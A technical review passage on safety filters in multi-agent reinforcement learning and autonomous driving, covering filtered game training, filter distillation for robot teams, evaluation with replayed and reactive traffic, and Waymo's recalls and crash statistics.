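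The method, Safety to Competence, trains a safety filter for each player against a worst-case opponent. The players then learn the task in a filtered game, in which every action passes through the filter before it takes effect. Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so if switching to another safe policy would improve a player's result in the original game, the same switch would improve it in the filtered game. The filtered game would then not be in equilibrium.

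The proof requires perfect filters and an opponent that also acts safely, so it does not cover an opponent that is willing to crash. The rules of the game discourage such recklessness, because the robot that was moving toward the other one faster loses if they collide. In a real collision between a car and a pedestrian, however, the car being at fault does not help the pedestrian.

During training, a player that practices only against its current opponent may lose the ability to beat earlier ones. The software therefore saves past versions of both players in a pool. In about a third of the simulated games, a player plays an opponent from this pool, preferably one it beats about half the time.

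The test was a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 m by 3 m field, each trying to reach the other's end line first. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In a simulated tournament against eight other versions of safe reinforcement learning, the new policies won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. Their strongest opponent in the tournament had a net win rate of 0.11 against them, or 11 more wins than losses per 100 games. The other methods' strongest opponents had net win rates between 0.54 and 0.75 against them.

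Four of the eight competitors used the same filter in the tournament but had trained without it. The filter raised their safety by up to 22 percentage points compared with the unfiltered versions, but it changed their win rates by at most 7 points. They kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct, so they could not play as they had learned to.

Wu and colleagues also had a real robot play against a human, with ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. The robot reached the target line in seven attacks and held the human off until time ran out in seven defenses. The best competing method succeeded in five attacks and six defenses. Even with the learned filter, the robot violated a safety rule in two attacks and one defense. Ten rounds per role are too few to establish that a method with one or two more wins is better.

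The measured exploitability is only a lower limit, because it reflects the strongest opponent in the tournament and a stronger one may exist. A rock-paper-scissors player who has met only opponents that choose rock or scissors can learn to play rock every time and never lose, until someone plays paper. The tournament opponents were finished policies from the nine methods. None of them had trained specifically against the final version of the policy it faced, but a persistent learner could do so over thousands of games. A low score is therefore good evidence that a policy resists the kinds of play in the tournament, but weak evidence that it would resist an opponent that is still learning.

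### Filters while a team learns

In a robot team, the other learners share a goal, but their early mistakes can still destroy hardware. A central safety filter can prevent this by correcting all the robots' proposed actions together in every cycle. But it needs every robot's position and plan, and the number of pairs of robots it must keep apart grows quickly, from 3 with three robots to 190 with twenty.

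In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) use a central filter of this kind only during training. Afterward, each robot acts on what it senses nearby, without a filter or communication. For twenty robots, the central filter took 16.9 milliseconds per cycle, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds regardless of team size.

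Simply switching the filter off doesn't work. During training, a robot may propose driving straight at a teammate. The filter turns this into a safe swerve, the robot reaches its goal, and the learning algorithm credits the original proposal. The robot never experiences the collision its proposal would have caused. It also rarely gets close to a collision, so it does not learn how to escape one.

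Gadipudi and colleagues address these problems separately. Their algorithm learns only from the corrected actions that the robots carried out. It also creates artificial situations in which robots are about to hit something, calculates what the filter would do, and trains the policy to imitate it. This step, called filter distillation, involves no risk because the robots never carry out these actions.

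They tested the parts separately on the hardest training task, in which three robots swapped places among four obstacles. They also ran the same policies, without further training, in a team of sixteen with two obstacles. All these tests were simulations without a filter:

| Training method | Three robots: episodes with a collision | Goals reached | Sixteen robots: episodes with a collision | Goals reached |
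|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Learning from corrected actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Distillation accounts for most of the safety. Adding reinforcement learning helped the larger team reach more goals, but it also led to more collisions.

Across all the training tasks, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when robots used only local sensing. Of these episodes, 1,200 tested how robots avoid one another, and the other 600 had a single robot moving among obstacles. A competing method that also removes its filter after training had collisions in up to 44% of episodes. When the new method's robots could observe the whole scene, they had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes on the hardest task because they passed too close to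 obstacles. Policies trained with three robots caused no collisions in teams of up to eight, but with twenty robots and random starting points, 3.3% of episodes had a collision.

The team also flew three to five small drones without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions, and a computer on the ground ran the policy.

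For robots that can change velocity instantly, a theorem connects the training error to safety. Suppose the original filter keeps a 10 cm margin and uses α = 1 per second, where α is the constant that limits how fast the margin may shrink. If the policy never approaches an obstacle more than 0.1 m/s faster than the filter would have allowed, the robot never uses up the margin, however long it drives.

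The training error is an average over the training situations, so it is a poor guide to errors in situations missing from training. The limit on the collision probability therefore includes a factor C, which accounts for how much more often a situation occurs in operation than in training. If a situation makes up 1% of the training data and 5% of real operation, C is at least 5, and the limit is at least five times as high. If the situation never occurred in training, there is no limit. An outsider that keeps learning could lead the team into such a situation, with no filter left to catch the mistake.

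The two projects treat the filter differently in operation, but in both, agents performed badly when operation did not match training. The touchdown players that first used the filter in the tournament stayed weak, and the robots whose filter was removed without distillation crashed.

### Does filtering cost performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not limit how well a robot can learn its task, though many researchers have assumed that it does. If the filter is perfect, blocking every unsafe action and no safe one, the best policy that a robot can learn with it earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy of any kind. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the robot can still learn any of them, and it turns anything else the robot proposes into safe behavior.

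Their experiments used a simulated car that drove to a goal among fixed pillars or circled inside a fixed wall. One of their filters checked by simulation that the car could still come to a stop. With this filter, the car had no safety violations during training in any of the five runs per task, and it performed at least as well as with unfiltered methods. But a stopped car is guaranteed to be safe in these tasks only because nothing else moves.

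The proof assumes a stationary environment, in which the probabilities of an action's outcomes in a given situation never change. Pedestrians can be part of such an environment if their habits are fixed, but not if they are learning, because a pedestrian who rarely steps in front of the car in the first month may do so routinely by the sixth.

The safety part of the result can still hold after this change. Whether an action is safe depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If the filter already allows for a pedestrian stepping out, how often pedestrians do so doesn't affect safety. The performance part no longer holds, because the best policy for the first month may perform poorly in the sixth.

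Suppose each stop delays the car by 6 seconds, and 10% of pedestrians step out at first. The average delay is 0.6 seconds per pedestrian. If 90% step out once they have learned that the car always stops, the average rises to 5.4 seconds. In both cases, the car may be driving as well as any safe car could, so under the theorem, filtering would cause no loss of performance. The theorem compares policies in a fixed environment, but here the filter's reliability changed the environment.

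Wu and colleagues point out that the result does not carry over directly to games between agents, and their own theorem replaces the fixed environment with an equilibrium. Players in an equilibrium have no reason to change their behavior, but agents that are still learning may be far from one, and the theorem does not ensure that they will reach it.

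## Tests in simulation and on real roads

In the previous example, pedestrians learned that the car always stops, and the average delay rose from 0.6 to 5.4 seconds per pedestrian. The car hit nobody in either period, so a test that counted only collisions would not have detected the change. Engineers need several measures to judge a filter, and must also decide how the other agents in the test will behave.

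### Measuring caution and progress

Collisions are the most direct measure of safety, but they are rare. If a filter has none in 1,000 runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. So engineers also count near misses, such as moments when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below 2 seconds. Near misses are common enough that two filters can be compared in fewer runs, but many are harmless. A car approaching a stopped one at 5 m/s crosses the 2-second threshold 10 m away, where gentle braking is enough to avoid a collision.

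Safety scores alone can favor a robot that doesn't move. nuPlan, a public benchmark for driving software, does not count a collision against the ego car if the ego car was standing still. A parked car would never be at fault under that rule, so nuPlan also sets the whole score to zero if the car makes too little progress. The reactive planner in the cafeteria study also had no unsafe runs, but it just waited when the crowd was dense.

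The share of actions that the filter overrides is easy to record but hard to interpret. If a filter that runs ten times a second overrides 1% of actions, it intervenes for a total of 6 seconds in a ten-minute drive. The total could come from one emergency stop or from sixty separate corrections too small for a passenger to notice. The share also depends on the task policy, since the filter rarely needs to override a careful one.

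A filter's conservatism is even harder to measure, because once the filter blocks an action, nobody can observe whether that action would have been safe. An engineer has to simulate the action, and the result depends on how the simulated people behave.

Average time to goal can hide freezing when it includes only completed trips. A robot that finishes nine trips in 60 seconds each and freezes on the tenth looks faster than one that finishes all ten in 70 seconds each. Tests should therefore count stalls separately. They should also measure the delays and hard braking that the ego agent causes for others, since its own trip may be quick and free of collisions because the others made room.

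### Replayed and reactive traffic

The easiest realistic test to run replays recorded traffic around the ego car. The recorded drivers follow their original paths whatever the ego car does, so the test cannot show how they would yield to it. For example, the car behind does not slow down if the ego car merges earlier than the recorded driver did, and it may brake even if the ego car never merges.

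Replay also leaves out reactions that the filter provokes. In the earlier example, some pedestrians took a braking car as an invitation to cross, but a recorded pedestrian who stayed on the sidewalk will stay there in every replay. In the test, a cautious filter therefore loses a little time but has no effect on anyone's behavior.

Simulated drivers who react bring in assumptions of their own. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other cars follow a standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, while the pedestrians still follow the recordings. The formula sets each car's acceleration:

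> acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)² ], where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap s* depends on a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T and the closing speed. The constants a and b are the driver's usual acceleration and braking.

Suppose the ego car merges at 10 m/s, 5 m ahead of a car travelling at its driver's preferred speed of 15 m/s. With s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 4 m/s², the desired gap is 35.75 m and the formula gives a deceleration of 51 m/s², which no car can achieve. Even if the simulator caps braking at 8 m/s², the simulated driver matches the ego car's speed before the gap closes by 1.6 m, because the formula doesn't include a reaction time. A person who takes 1 second to react would close the entire 5 m gap before starting to brake.

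| Driver behind the merging car | Gap of 5 m | Gap of 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed at a constant 15 m/s | Collision | Collision |
| Intelligent Driver Model, braking capped at 8 m/s² | No collision | No collision |
| Person with a 1-second reaction time | Collision | No collision if they brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |

Replay would make a reasonable merge at 10 m look reckless, and the reactive model would reward a dangerous merge at 5 m. A planner tuned against the reactive model could learn to push into any gap.

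nuPlan-R, an extension from 2025, replaces the formula with a learned model of drivers, to capture more of the variety in human driving. But it shares the weakness of other response models trained on recordings. At the invented crossing described earlier, such a simulator could reproduce the 96% of drivers who yielded and miss the 30% who would not.

The choice of traffic can also change which method looks best, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' crowd tests. If a filter does well both in replay and among drivers who react late, its result depends less on any one assumption about how people respond.

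### Accurate forecasts and good driving

Researchers usually score a forecaster by the average distance between its predictions and where people actually went. This score counts errors the same way whether or not they affect what the robot should do. Suppose 100 people stand beside the road and one of them steps 3 m into it. A forecaster that predicts everyone will stay put has an average error of 3 cm, but the car drives at the person who stepped out. A second forecaster is off by 20 cm for everyone but predicts the step. A safety filter needs the second forecaster, even though its average error is nearly seven times as large.

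Better average accuracy may bring little benefit, as in the planner tests in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* and Stratton and colleagues' block-tower experiment. The riskier network even scored better on the accuracy measure that Tang and colleagues examined. These results come from different robots and tests, but none supports choosing a predictor for a filter by accuracy score alone. An engineer would do better to install each candidate in the filter and measure collisions and delays in traffic that reacts to the vehicle.

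### More assertive driverless cars

Waymo, the largest source of public evidence on driverless cars in service, decided that its cars had been too timid. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." He says this is necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymo cars downtown, and that her car had once waited for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

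Bindley explains in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that Waymo cars used to let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop together. Now a Waymo car that arrives first is more likely to take its turn. A pedestrian in San Francisco noticed a Waymo car accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. That is safe if he keeps walking, or if the car is still slow enough to stop if he turns back.

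These are anecdotes and a company's account of its own decision, and they do not measure how much the driving changed. Ludwick's explanation also leaves open whether Waymo loosened a safety filter or changed the task policy. It does show that a company with a large fleet regarded excess caution as a practical problem. (Less timid cars may also give people less reason to take advantage of them, though Ludwick does not offer that as a motive.)

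### What caused the incidents

A driverless car may stop in traffic because its planner or filter is overcautious, or for other reasons. It can also err by moving when it should have waited. The table sorts Waymo's best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 by what regulators, the company and news organizations have established.

| Incident | Established cause | Forecasting of other road users |
|---|---|---|
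| Cars drove past stopped school buses, fall 2025 | Cars wrongly concluded that they were blocking a priority vehicle | Documented cause |
| More school bus violations after the fix | Under investigation | Not established |
| Car struck a child near a school, January 2026 | Under investigation | Not established |
| Cars entered freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | Wrong priorities among hazards, unrecognized work zones | Not named as a cause |
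| Cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes, recall of May 2026 | Wrong response to water | Not involved |
| Cars stalled after fireworks, July 2026 | Gridlock, flat batteries | Not named as a cause |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Company still working on a remedy | Not named as a cause |
| Car tried to pass a police roadblock, November 2026 | None established | Not established |
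| Collision at an intersection directed by an officer, recall of November 2026 | Something temporarily obstructed the officer | Not named as a cause |

Forecasting is a documented cause only in the school bus case. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some cars that were correctly waiting for a bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they might be in the bus's way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

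This is almost the opposite of freezing, because a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing others made them move too soon. Waymo also says the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed the buses. A filter that checked only for collisions might have allowed the move, because a child still hidden behind the bus is not yet in the car's path. The fix puts stopping for a school bus ahead of clearing the way, so the car should stay stopped even if the forecast is wrong again.

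Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The later violations may have a different cause. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating the collision with the child in Santa Monica, California.

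The freeway incidents led to the strongest action by a regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars drove past ramp closure signs in six events in Phoenix in April and drove between the cones marking a closed lane in seven events in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on June 25.

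But the problem returned, with eleven more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 9, none involving a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. A department spokesperson attributed the order to repeated entries into active construction zones and said that an attempt to get past a highway patrol traffic break also contributed (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which affected five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles.

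In a traffic break, patrol cars slow all lanes so that crews can clear the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the Waymo car edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and how officers then moved to close the gap. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* argues that a driver who had never seen this maneuver would still understand that the police wanted everyone to stay behind them, because driving is a social activity as well as a rule-based one. On that reading, the car failed to infer what the officers intended, which is plausible but has not been confirmed by any regulator.

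The remaining cases have little to do with predicting other agents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a flooded lane and did not stop. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of cars stalled in gridlock after the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco, and that crews towed several that had run out of charge. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection and eventually called the police. Either an overcautious filter or a technical fault could cause such a long wait, so the wait alone does not identify the cause.

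None of these incidents is a documented case of the freezing robot problem, but cases could go unreported because a short, unnecessary stop rarely leads to a recall or a news story. California updated its rules for driverless cars in April 2026, and a background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) lists the collection of operating data among the main changes. Data on stalls would help investigators identify freezing only if they included which action the task policy proposed, whether a filter rejected it, and which forecast or bound the filter used.

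### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the most extensive comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles in five areas without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same roads. The comparison includes crashes that other people caused.

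The first figure is based on few crashes. Waymo reports a difference of 55, which implies about 3 crashes instead of the roughly 58 expected from the human benchmark. A count of 3 could occur by chance if the long-run average were anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between roughly 85% and 99%, even if the benchmark is exact. For airbag crashes, the figures imply about 78 instead of 435, which gives a narrower range of about 78% to 86%.

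Waymo has an interest in the result, so ideally an independent team would repeat the calculation. A peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles reached a similar conclusion. According to eWeek's summary, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found that the cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Both kinds of crash often depend on what someone else does next.

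Still, the comparison can't isolate the contribution of a safety filter, because it compares a whole service with a population of drivers. Waymo's cars have no drunk or texting drivers, their sensors cover all directions, and remote staff can assist them. The company also decides where they drive, and can withdraw them from freeways when something goes wrong. All of this could lower the crash rate even if the filter did nothing. NHTSA's recall reports don't isolate the filter either, since they list the automated driving system as a single component.

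The same difficulty applies to Waymo's more assertive driving. In December 2025, Bindley reported a 91% reduction in serious crashes, and the figure is now 95%. This is mildly reassuring, because the figure should have fallen if assertiveness had caused many serious crashes. But the estimates are based on a few crashes, and Waymo changed much else in the same period.

Crash statistics also leave out most of the incidents in the table. The cars that passed school buses in fall 2025 and those that entered closed lanes hit nobody, so they did not add to the crash count, even though a regulator judged the freeway driving an imminent hazard. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison used human benchmarks for surface streets only, so it provides no evidence about freeways.

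To isolate the filter's effect, engineers would have to compare the same cars with and without it, but no company could responsibly run that experiment on public roads. Instead, engineers can simulate what would have happened in each recorded intervention if the filter had allowed the original action. If the filter braked for a pedestrian, for example, they have to model whether that person would have stepped out in front of a car that kept going.
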